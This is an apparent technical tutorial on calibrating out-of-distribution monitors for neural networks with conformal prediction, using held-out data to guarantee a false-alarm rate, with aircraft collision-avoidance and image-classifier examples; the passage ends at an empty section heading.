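# Calibrating an out-of-domain monitor on held-out data for a guaranteed error rate

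## What an out-of-domain monitor does and why its data are split

An out-of-domain monitor, more often called an out-of-distribution detector in the literature, checks each input to an AI system and either accepts or flags it, depending on whether it resembles the conditions that engineers built the system for. Monitors are useful because a neural network returns an output for any input, and usually a worse one when the input doesn't resemble its training data. The response to an alarm depends on the system. For self-driving cars, *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) suggests falling back on a redundant branch with different training data or sensors, or entering an emergency mode that shuts the function down as soon as possible.

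An out-of-domain monitor ranks inputs from familiar to strange, and its designer must decide how strange an input has to be to trigger an alarm. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that practitioners often set this threshold by intuition or by looking at plots, and then cannot tell how often the monitor will flag ordinary inputs by mistake. To control that rate, the designer can choose a limit, say 5%, and calibrate the threshold on held-out data, which played no part in building the monitor, so that an ordinary input triggers an alarm with probability at most 5%. This guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and it covers false alarms but not strange inputs that the monitor misses.

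### A monitor for a collision-avoidance network

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose decision logic is a very large table of numbers. Neural networks can replace the table, and Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) report in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that this reduces storage by a factor of 1,000. Once a second, the network receives the state of an encounter and outputs an advisory, such as that there is currently no threat. VCAS, a simplified version for vertical manoeuvres, uses the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the seconds until their closest approach, and the previous advisory. HCAS, the horizontal version, has seven inputs, including range, bearing and both aircraft's speeds.

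Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved networks of this kind safe, but only under bounds on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Safety evidence for a network generally depends on conditions like these, so it helps to have a monitor on board that checks them.

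Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, built a monitor for both networks from recorded states, 622,110 for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. Their method puts a bell-shaped bump around each recorded state and combines the bumps into a single number, the affinity, which is 1 at a recorded state and falls towards 0 far from all of them. A companion paper from the same group, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), describes its VCAS and HCAS data as simulated near mid-air collisions, so the states were not recorded in flight.

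### Two meanings of "domain"

In safety engineering, designers write down a system's domain as its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which they specify the system. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a description of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one, the ODD, for the AI component. For VCAS the ODD is a box: an altitude difference of up to 3,000 feet either way, an own vertical speed of up to 3,000 feet per minute either way, 0 to 40 seconds to closest approach, and nine possible previous advisories. The intruder flies level throughout. A few lines of code can check whether a state lies in that box, without any statistics.

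In machine learning, the domain is usually the distribution of the data used to build the system. Sämann and Gross follow this usage and treat "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" as interchangeable. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the two senses with the example of a car developed for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it even if the training data include only a few images of that sign.

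Training data can fall outside the specified ODD, and parts of the ODD can lack data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 7,868 of 12,212 synthetic training images of runways, about 64%, were inside the ODD of a landing system. In the collision-avoidance data, by contrast, the recorded states leave large parts of the specified box empty. Christensen and colleagues tested their monitor on a million artificial points, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged box and half scattered around recorded states. At a threshold calibrated for a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor rejected 41% of the points inside the VCAS specification and 54% of those inside the HCAS specification.

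The 10% refers to future states that arise the way the recorded ones did. The test points did not, so their alarm rate does not show that the calibration failed. But anyone who read "in-domain" as "within the specification" would have misjudged that rate by a factor of four or five. From here on, "in-domain" means from the same distribution as the calibration data.

The calibration data for a false-alarm rate must therefore also be representative, meaning that they follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. Stefani and colleagues distinguish this from completeness, which means that the data span all the combinations of conditions in the ODD. A calibration set spread evenly over the VCAS box would be complete, but it would give the wrong false-alarm rate if actual encounters cluster in one corner.

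Being inside either kind of domain is not the same as being safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that the monitor's region includes unsafe conditions that occur in the records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded.

### Score, threshold and the two errors

A monitor gives each input a score, and from here on a higher score means a more unusual input. Affinity is higher for more familiar inputs, so the VCAS monitor can use 1 minus the affinity as its score. The accepted region is the set of all inputs whose score is at or below the threshold, so raising the threshold enlarges the region. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) describes detection research as the work of designing scores, and conformal prediction, the statistical method behind most of the calibration in this report, as a way to interpret them.

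Two of the four possible outcomes are errors:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|
| **In-domain input** | correct | false alarm |
| **Out-of-domain input** | missed detection | correct |

When the scores overlap, as they usually do, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Sämann and Gross built a monitor around a network trained on street scenes at dawn, and measured how well an added decoder could reconstruct each new image. Dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels (higher is better), while images of fog, night, winter and other conditions mostly scored between 13 and 20. A threshold of 18 therefore misses the out-of-domain images that reconstruct well, while a threshold of 20 flags many ordinary dawn images. Averaging over 50 consecutive images separated the groups completely in their data, but added a ten-second delay.

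The two errors also need different data. To measure false alarms, a designer needs only in-domain inputs that the monitor has not yet seen, and counts how many it flags. Measuring missed detections is harder because it requires out-of-domain inputs, and the result holds only for the kind supplied. Christensen and colleagues, for example, treated one patch of the VCAS box as out-of-domain, consisting of states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. Their monitor, built without any data from the patch, accepted 4.2% of held-out states from it, which is the missed-detection rate for that patch. The rate fell to 0.55% when they also gave the algorithm states from the patch as negative examples. The monitor might accept a much smaller or larger share of states that are out-of-domain in some other way, such as those with a faulty altitude reading.

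Dario and colleagues instead measure the share of dangerous images that a monitor accepts and the share of safe images that it rejects, where "dangerous" means that the runway detector gets the image wrong. This requires a third kind of data, labels for whether the detector was right, because networks make mistakes on familiar inputs and sometimes get strange ones right.

### Why the fitting data give a bad threshold

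A threshold chosen so that 95% of the data used to fit the monitor pass is usually too tight. The fitting procedure shaped the score around those points, so they look more familiar than new data from the same source will.

The VCAS monitor is an extreme case because every state in the fitted set sits at the centre of its own bump, so each has an affinity of exactly 1 and a score of exactly 0. A threshold set from those scores would be 0, and the monitor would accept exact repeats of recorded states and reject nearly everything else. For a 10% false-alarm rate, held-out states give a score threshold of 0.0077 for VCAS (affinity 0.9923) and 0.0139 for HCAS (affinity 0.9861). Raising the threshold from 0 to these small values lets the monitors accept about nine in ten new in-domain states instead of almost none.

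Most detectors fit their data less closely, and the shortcut works tolerably well with some of them. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) used training scores to set the thresholds of a detector that models the data as a mixture of bell curves, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On held-out data, the achieved rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% for four benchmarks with fewer dimensions. It drifted above the target on the two with the most, which the paper attributes to the density model degrading there. But finding out where the shortcut failed required held-out data, and a designer who has held-out data may as well set the threshold on them. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) sets its threshold on held-out data for the same reason, and calls the problem an in-sample bias.

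### Three data sets, five steps

The designer therefore splits the in-domain data into three sets. The fitting set determines the score, and with it the shape of the accepted region. The calibration set determines the threshold, and so the region's size. The designer doesn't use the third, a post-calibration test set, until both are final. This set is needed because the threshold was chosen to produce roughly the target rate on the calibration data, so those data can't reveal a bug in the deployed scoring code, for instance. If the designer adjusts the threshold after a disappointing test result, the test set has become a second calibration set, and the designer needs a new test set.

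The procedure then runs as follows.

1. **Fit.** Build the score from the fitting set, and finish any adjustment against known out-of-domain examples. Christensen and colleagues set their calibration records aside before this step, then remove near-duplicates from the rest, since repeated states distort the shape of the region. The calibration records keep their duplicates. A false-alarm rate counts inputs as often as they turn up, so a common state should weigh more than a rare one.
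2. **Score the calibration set** with the finished score.
3. **Set the threshold.** Choose the significance level alpha, the highest false-alarm probability that is acceptable, and place the threshold so that roughly a share alpha of the calibration scores lies above it. The exact rule includes a small correction for the size of the set. (Christensen and colleagues write epsilon for this level and keep the letter alpha for affinity.)
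4. **Freeze it.** This applies to the whole path from raw input to score as well as to the threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes a fixed score pipeline a condition of validity, so rescaling the images differently after calibration is enough to void the guarantee.
5. **Test.** Open the test set and count the alarms. Christensen and colleagues did this on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, with 5,000 fresh in-domain points per run and 20 repetitions. For a target of 10% the observed rates lay between 9.85% and 10.35%, and for a target of 1% between 0.63% and 1.10%.

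Splitting the data leaves fewer records for fitting, because some are reserved for calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe resampling methods that use each record for both purposes, but these methods' guarantees do not match the plain split's exact guarantee.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on one assumption about the data, that the calibration inputs and the new in-domain input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. For example, if ten cards with different numbers are shuffled and turned over one by one, the last card has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest, the same as every other card. These draws are exchangeable but not independent, since a card that has appeared cannot appear again. Independent draws from one distribution are also exchangeable.

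Suppose nine of the cards are calibration scores and the tenth is the score of a new in-domain input. If the threshold is the highest of the nine, the new score exceeds it with probability at most one in ten. This holds whatever the score measures and however well it detects out-of-domain inputs. It would not hold if the nine were scores from the fitting data, because the fitting procedure lowered those scores but not the new one.

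Time-ordered data are the standard example of data that are not exchangeable. In a single VCAS encounter, the time to closest approach falls every second, so the latest state nearly always has the least time left, and shuffling the states would give a sequence that no encounter produces. Groups of similar records are also a problem. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. Calibrating on near-copies of the fitting data, like calibrating on the fitting data itself, gives a threshold that is too tight for a runway the system has never seen.

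Christensen and colleagues pick their calibration records at random from the whole pool, which makes them exchangeable with any other record randomly left out of the fitting. No way of splitting the data can guarantee that they are also exchangeable with a state from a future encounter, because that depends on how the pool was produced and what happens in that encounter.

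## Turning a detector into a region with one adjustable size

The ten-card argument works because each input is reduced to a single number. An accepted region in many dimensions can have thousands of adjustable parameters, and tuning them all on the calibration data would mean fitting the monitor again. The designer therefore has to fix every parameter except the region's size before calibration starts.

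### Nested regions

Any score leaves exactly one number open. Write s(x) for the score of an input x, and R(t) for the region that the monitor accepts at threshold t:

R(t) = {x : s(x) ≤ t}

An input that passes at t = 3 also passes at t = 4, so R(3) lies inside R(4). Regions with this property are called nested.

A designer can also start from the regions and derive the score. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2019), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, begin with a nested family of sets indexed by t and define the score of a point as the smallest t whose set contains it, which they informally think of as a radius. They find starting with a shape more intuitive than starting with a formula for a score. Their sets contain possible answers to a prediction problem rather than inputs to a monitor, but the construction carries over unchanged. The calibration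 guarantee holds for any nested family, as *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) also points out, so the designer can choose any shape.

Two scores that rank all inputs in the same order produce the same family of regions. If a designer squares a distance score and changes the threshold from 3 to 9, the monitor accepts the same inputs.

### Ellipsoids

One of the simplest shapes is an ellipsoid around the data. The designer computes the mean μ of the fitting set and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

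d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In one dimension, the distance d(x) is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. In several dimensions, all points at the same distance form an ellipsoid around μ. The fitting set determines the ellipsoid's centre, orientation and proportions, and calibration determines its radius. To check an input, the monitor computes d(x) and compares it with that radius.

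Suppose two quantities each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each quantity is two standard deviations from its mean. But the Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because these quantities rarely move in opposite directions. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses a similar picture to explain why a monitor that checks each neuron of a network separately can miss unusual combinations.

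When the monitored system is a classifier, detectors usually compute the distance on the network's internal features, with one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, so the accepted region is a union of identical ellipsoids that grow together. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) omits the square root from the formula and adds a minus sign so that high values mean familiar inputs, but neither change affects the family of regions.

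If the data followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, and the designer knew its mean and covariance, the radius could be calculated without calibration. In two dimensions, for instance, 95% of a Gaussian distribution lies within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45. But network features often aren't Gaussian. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the performance of these detectors varies a lot between networks. They connected this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which indicate severe violations of the Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 consistently improved detection in experiments on 44 models. The rescaling improves the shape of the region, but calibration on held-out data gives a valid radius even without it.

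### Boxes around neuron activations

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) monitor a classifier by watching the neurons in one or more of its later layers. To build the monitor, they run the network on its training data and collect the neuron values for each class, using only inputs that the network classifies correctly. They divide each class's values into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster, so each neuron gets an interval from its lowest to its highest value in that cluster. The monitor accepts a new input if its neuron values fall inside any of the boxes for the class the network predicts. If the monitor watches several layers, the input must pass in all of them.

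A box needs only two stored numbers per neuron, however large the training set. But it gives a yes-or-no answer, so a designer who wants to calibrate it has to turn it into a nested family of regions. Henzinger and colleagues do this by enlarging all the boxes around their centres by the same factor, gamma.

Suppose a single neuron has an interval from 0 to 10, so its centre is 5 and each border is 5 away. A value of 10.45 is 5.45 from the centre, so the interval has to grow to 5.45 / 5 = 1.09 times its size to include it. This enlargement of 0.09 gives a new interval from −0.45 to 10.45. For a box with many neurons, the score is the largest of these ratios, because the box must include every neuron's value. If the class has several boxes, the score is the smallest result among them, because the input only has to fit in one box.

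Scaling each interval in proportion to its width adds little room for neurons that barely varied during training. In a small example in the same paper, one class has a box with intervals from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. An input with values 0.05 and 0.30 misses the first interval by 0.01, but the box's intervals would have to widen by half to include it. A neuron that was constant in the fitting set has an interval of zero width, which no factor can enlarge. A designer can avoid this by extending each interval by a fixed amount instead, an option Henzinger and colleagues mention.

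The same boxes can therefore produce different nested families. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes two further scores. One adds up the distances by which neurons overshoot their intervals, so the value of 10.45 contributes 0.45. The other counts the neurons outside their intervals. At a threshold of 1, the counting score accepts an input with a single neuron outside its interval, no matter how far outside. All three scores give 0 or the equivalent to an input inside a box, but they add other inputs in different orders as the threshold rises.

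### How "Outside the Box" chose gamma

Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the choice of gamma on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on five of the ten digits, built the boxes from the training images, and ran the monitor on test images of all ten. For each image outside the boxes, they computed the enlargement that would bring it inside, and then plotted the rates of false alarms and detections against gamma. From this plot they concluded that avoiding false alarms altogether, with as many detections as possible, takes a gamma of 0.09. (Their text defines gamma as the ratio to the border, which would be 1.09, but 0.09 is the increase beyond it.)

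This result doesn't guarantee anything about new images. They picked 0.09 because it removed every false alarm in the plot, so its success on those test images is no evidence about others. The next batch might contain an ordinary digit that needs 0.12 to avoid a false alarm.

The test images weren't used to build the boxes, so they could have served as a calibration set if the researchers had fixed a rule in advance, such as taking the largest enlargement that any image of a known digit requires. About half of the 10,000 test images show known digits, so by the card argument, a new image of a known digit would then exceed the threshold with probability at most about 1 in 5,000. The card argument doesn't cover choosing gamma by eye from curves that also show the detections, because that choice can depend on the results.

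In other experiments they set the size of the boxes without a target rate. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, they enlarged the boxes by 10% after training because the training images, fewer than 1,000 per class, were too few for the boxes to settle. They also extended the boxes to cover the test images of the known classes, to simulate a monitor with enough data. As they expected, this eliminated the false alarms, since a box always accepts the inputs used to build it.

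### Kernels cut at a threshold

The monitor that Christensen and colleagues built for VCAS and HCAS can follow data of almost any outline. The bump around each recorded state xᵢ is a Gaussian kernel:

aᵢ(x) = exp[−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)]

The expression in the exponent is a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from one recorded state instead of from the mean of all of them. The affinity of x combines the N bumps:

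a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

When the bumps are low at x, the affinity is close to their sum. For example, 0.05 and 0.04 combine to 0.088. Higher bumps combine to a value further below their sum, such as 0.7 for 0.5 and 0.4, and the affinity cannot exceed 1.

The fitting set determines the position and width of every bump. In densely recorded areas, the width can reach √(ln N) times the median nearest-neighbour distance, or about 3.6 times for N = 600,000 records. Isolated records get much narrower bumps, so that a stray record doesn't make a large area around it count as in-domain. If the designer has examples of out-of-domain states, the algorithm finds the one with the highest affinity, narrows the bump that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every example's affinity is below a set limit.

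The affinity cut-off is then the only value left to set, and lowering it enlarges the region. The monitor checks an input by computing the input's affinity from the bumps and comparing it with the cut-off.

Changing the cut-off can change the region's shape as well as its size. Suppose two records lie on a line, at 0 and 4, with bumps of width 1. At a cut-off of 0.5, the accepted region is two separate intervals, each reaching about 1.2 on either side of its record. The affinity halfway between the records is 0.25, so at a cut-off of 0.2 the intervals have merged into one. The regions are still nested, and the fitting set determines the whole sequence of outlines in advance, so the cut-off is still the only number to choose during calibration.

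### Scalable classifiers and probabilistic scaling

Ellipsoids, boxes and kernel regions can each be enlarged in an obvious way. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) gives a general condition for any classifier that separates "safe" from "unsafe" inputs. A scalable classifier computes a number f(x, ρ) from the input x and a parameter ρ, and predicts "safe" when that number is below zero. For every input, f must be continuous and strictly increasing in ρ, negative when ρ is low enough, and positive when ρ is high enough.

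Under these conditions, f crosses zero exactly once for each input as ρ rises, at a value ρ̄(x). The input is inside the safe region for every ρ below ρ̄(x) and outside it for every ρ at or above it. The regions are therefore nested and shrink as ρ rises, whereas a region defined by a radius would grow with the radius. A monitor that should give higher scores to more unusual inputs can use −ρ̄(x) as its score.

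Any classifier that compares a number with zero becomes scalable if the designer adds ρ to that number. One example is support vector data description, which looks for the smallest sphere, with centre w and radius R, that encloses the target data. Its scalable version is

f(x, ρ) = ‖x − w‖² − R² + ρ

With R = 5, an input at distance 6 from the centre gives 36 − 25 + ρ = 0, so ρ̄ = −11 and the score is 11. The squared radius has to grow by 11, from 25 to 36, for the boundary to reach this input. An input at distance 3 has a score of −16, because the squared radius could shrink by 16 before the boundary reached it. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) uses this movement of the boundary as the score for conformal prediction. The sphere can also lie in a transformed space, and its outline in the original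 space may then be irregular.

Carlevaro and colleagues calibrate ρ on unsafe examples to limit the probability that an input is unsafe and still inside the region, an error that resembles a missed detection. To limit false alarms instead, a designer would keep the same family of regions but calibrate ρ on in-domain records.

They calibrate with probabilistic scaling, a method that overlapping groups of researchers had developed for control engineering. *Chance-constrained sets approximation* (Mammarella, Mirasierra and colleagues, 2022) describes a region by a centre, a shape and a scale factor γ that multiplies the shape. Each data point then gets its own scale. In *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling* (Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues, 2021), this is the smallest scale at which an error band around a prediction contains the true value. If a model predicts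 20 with an estimated error of 2, and the true value is 23, the point's scale is 3 / 2 = 1.5. The procedure sets aside a fixed number of the largest scales and uses the largest one left. A theorem gives the number of samples this requires.

In the same way, a monitor can assign each calibration input the smallest scale at which the region contains it. For an ellipsoid, this scale is the input's Mahalanobis distance. For the interval from 0 to 10, an input of 10.45 has a scale of 1.09. Mammarella and colleagues instead need a region that fits inside randomly varying constraints, so they assign each sample the largest scale that still fits and keep one of the smallest of these scales.

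### What the scale secures and what the shape decides

The shape needs no guarantee before calibration. Mammarella and colleagues show this with two starting shapes for the same problem, built from 100 and 1,000 sampled constraints. The procedure shrank the first, which was too large, to 0.8954 times its original size and enlarged the second, which was smaller than necessary, to 1.2389 times its original size. After scaling, both had the same probabilistic guarantee.

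The scale therefore secures the monitor's false-alarm rate whatever the shape, but the shape determines how many out-of-domain inputs the monitor catches, and a bad one can make the monitor useless. Suppose a system has two inputs, each between 0 and 100, and the in-domain data form two equally common clusters, one around (5, 5) and the other around (95, 95), each with a radius of 2. A designer who overlooked the second cluster uses a disc centred on (5, 5). The calibration data include both clusters, so for a 5% false-alarm rate the disc has to cover nine tenths of the second cluster as well. Its radius grows to about 129, so it accepts more than 99% of the square of possible inputs.

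Two small discs of radius 1.95, one on each cluster, give the same 5% false-alarm rate and together accept about 0.2% of the square. If strange inputs are spread evenly over the square, the large disc misses nearly all of them and the small discs miss almost none, although both monitors meet the same false-alarm guarantee. The large disc is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random, which would catch 5% of the strange ones.

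The prediction-error example from Mirasierra and colleagues shows a milder form of the problem. The typical error grows with the distance of x from 0, and they calibrate a band of constant width so that at most 5% of errors fall outside it. The band extends 10.77 on either side of the prediction, while the exact 95% limit is 3.4 at x = 0 and 13.4 at x = 2.5, the edge of the range. If the band served as a monitor, an error of 8 at x = 0 would pass, even though it is more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Dividing each error by its estimated size before calibrating gives a band whose width varies with that estimate, under the same guarantee.

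Calibration finds a region close to the smallest one in the given family that reaches the target rate. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) shows this for prediction sets, with an error that vanishes as the calibration set grows. But calibration can only choose regions from that family, so more calibration data would not help the disc on (5, 5). According to Gupta and colleagues, the ideal family consists of the regions where the probability density exceeds a given level. A designer would need to know the density to build these regions, and the constructions above approximate it in different ways.

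Simple shapes have difficulty fitting data with gaps or hollows. Christensen and colleagues compared their kernel region with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. The hull accepted 54.7% of held-out states in the VCAS patch they had left out of the data, while the kernel region accepted 4.2%. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse for neuron values, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons vary over different ranges. They also tried octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

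A more detailed shape also needs more fitting data. Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of boxes per class on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With their preferred clustering method, more boxes improved detection on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, more boxes slightly worsened detection of unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, because the highest and lowest values in a small cluster are unreliable.

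Designers therefore often want to compare several shapes before settling on one. Comparing them on the fitting set, or on other data set aside for this purpose, doesn't affect the guarantee. Comparing calibrated regions on the calibration set and keeping the best one weakens it, because that region may have done best by chance on those records. Carlevaro and colleagues correct for this by fixing a finite list of candidates in advance and applying Bonferroni's inequality, which adds up the probabilities that the guarantee fails for each candidate. A longer list requires more calibration data for the same confidence. The result can still be useless if the list has no good candidate. Since their guarantee limits the unsafe inputs that are accepted, a badly chosen classifier ends up with a very small region that rejects most of the safe inputs too.

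## How the calibration set fixes the threshold

Once the score is final, a counting rule turns the calibration set into a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule for outlier detection. For n calibration inputs and a significance level alpha, the designer does the following:

1. Compute the n calibration scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
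2. Compute k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and flag every new input that scores higher.

Suppose a designer has 199 calibration inputs and chooses an alpha of 0.05. Then k is 0.95 × 200 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. Nine calibration scores lie above it (if no two are equal), and a new in-domain input triggers an alarm with probability at most 10/200, or 5%.

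The formula has n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new input along with the calibration inputs. The difference matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 calibration scores and a 5% target, the rule gives 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20. The threshold is then the 20th smallest score, and the false-alarm probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. Using n would give 0.95 × 20 = 19, and setting the threshold at the 19th smallest score raises the false-alarm probability to 2/21, or 9.5%, even though only 5% of the calibration scores lie above it.

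The rule flags only high scores, although a designer could also flag unusually low ones and divide alpha between the two ends. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), which uses the rule to reject inputs to a generative model, assigns all of alpha to high scores. Low scores in that setting indicate the most ordinary inputs, so flagging them would waste part of alpha.

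### Why the false-alarm probability is at most alpha

The proof extends the argument about the ten cards. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give several versions of it. The simplest assumes that no two scores are equal:

1. **The scores are exchangeable.** The designer built the score from other data, so the same fixed function applies to the calibration inputs and the new input. If the inputs are exchangeable, their scores are too.
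2. **Every rank is equally likely.** Sort the new score together with the n calibration scores. By exchangeability, the new score has each rank from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).
3. **Only high ranks cause an alarm.** The new score exceeds the kth smallest calibration score exactly when at least k calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is k + 1 or higher.
4. **Count these ranks.** There are n + 1 − k of them, so the false-alarm probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), this is at most alpha.

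With 199 calibration inputs, ten of the 200 possible ranks (191 to 200) cause an alarm. None of the steps requires a large n, a particular distribution or a good score, so a monitor that gave every input a random score would have the same guarantee.

The rule is also not much stricter than it needs to be. The quantile lemma in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) implies that, without ties, the false-alarm probability is at most 1/(n + 1) below α. The probability equals α when α(n + 1) is a whole number, as it is with 199 calibration inputs and an α of 5%. Adding a 200th input would lower it to 10/201, or 4.98%.

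Step 1 would fail if we had used the calibration inputs to build the score, because we did not use the new input. Full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, also restores the symmetry. It fits the score to the new input along with all the others, so no data have to be held out. But a monitor would have to refit its score for every new input, which is hardly practical in a collision-avoidance system that updates its advice once a second.

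### Equal scores

Some scores, such as the number of neurons outside their intervals, take only a few values, so ties are common. Suppose 150 of the 199 calibration inputs have a count of 0, 30 have a count of 1, 15 have a count of 2, and 4 have a higher count. The 190th smallest score is 2, so the monitor flags counts of 3 or more. Only 4 of the 199 inputs have counts that high, so the false-alarm rate is probably closer to 2% than to 5%.

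The guarantee still holds when scores tie. If ties are broken at random, every rank is again equally likely, and a score strictly above the threshold still has one of the top ten ranks. The probability of such a score is therefore at most 10/200. But the monitor has to accept inputs that score exactly at the threshold. If it also flagged those inputs, which have a count of 2, it would flag 19 of the 199 calibration inputs, nearly 10%.

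A designer who wants to use the full 5% can build the random draw into the monitor. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) notes that an added tie-breaking sequence can always remove ties. But the monitor may then flag one of two identical inputs and accept the other, which would be hard to defend in a safety review.

### The smallest usable calibration set

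The rule needs a kth smallest score, so k cannot be larger than n. This requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1

| Alpha | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

When the calibration set is just large enough to guarantee an error rate of alpha, the threshold is the highest calibration score. With fewer inputs, even that score is too low for the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity, so a monitor would accept every input and raise no false alarms, but it would also miss every out-of-domain input.

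The minimum calibration set size is easy to overlook when data are scarce. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), which covers fast approximations of plasma stability in fusion devices, notes that nine labelled cases from a new device are enough for a valid prediction interval at an alpha of 10%. It sets the threshold for out-of-distribution alarms at the 99th percentile of the in-distribution scores, or at their maximum when there are few of them. By the ranking argument, a threshold at the maximum of 30 scores gives a false-alarm probability of 1/31, or 3.2%, so switching to the maximum does not preserve the 1% rate implied by the 99th percentile.

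### The same rule as a p-value

A monitor can also report how extreme an input's score is among the calibration scores. The conformal p-value of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the monitor flags x if p(x) ≤ α. In the example with 199 calibration inputs, an input whose score is matched or exceeded by three calibration scores has a p-value of 4/200, or 0.02, and triggers an alarm at 5%. With nine such scores the p-value is 0.05, which still triggers one, and with ten it is 0.055, which does not. This is the threshold rule in another form, because an input exceeds the 190th smallest score exactly when at most nine calibration scores are as high as its own.

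The p-value tests the null hypothesis that x comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from the ideal case in which the designer knows the distribution of in-domain scores. The exact p-value would then be the probability that an in-domain input scores at least as high as x. In practice the designer doesn't know this distribution and uses the calibration scores instead. The added 1s correct for the limited number of calibration scores.

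If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the p-value is equally likely to be 1/200, 2/200 and so on up to 1. The probability that it is at or below any level t is therefore at most t, and ties can only lower this probability. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis, so a false alarm is a type I error and a missed detection is a type II error. The test limits only type I errors, and Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that its power to detect anomalies depends on the score.

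The 1 in the numerator stands for the new input. Without the 1, an input that scored above all 199 calibration inputs would have a p-value of 0, and the monitor would flag it at every alpha. One in-domain input in 200 scores that high by chance, so at an alpha of 0.1% the false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, five times the limit. With the 1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5%, so the monitor never raises an alarm at an alpha of 0.1%.

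The inequality in the p-value formula has to match the direction of the score. Bates and colleagues give strange inputs low scores, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* gives strange inputs high scores but prints the same inequality in its formula. A monitor that used the formula as printed would give the strangest inputs the highest p-values and accept them.

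P-values are convenient when a system has more than one response. A car could warn its driver at 0.05 and start an emergency stop at 0.01, with a separate false-alarm limit for each response and no second calibration. The threshold rule would need two thresholds, the 190th and the 198th smallest of the 199 scores.

### An average over calibration sets and inputs

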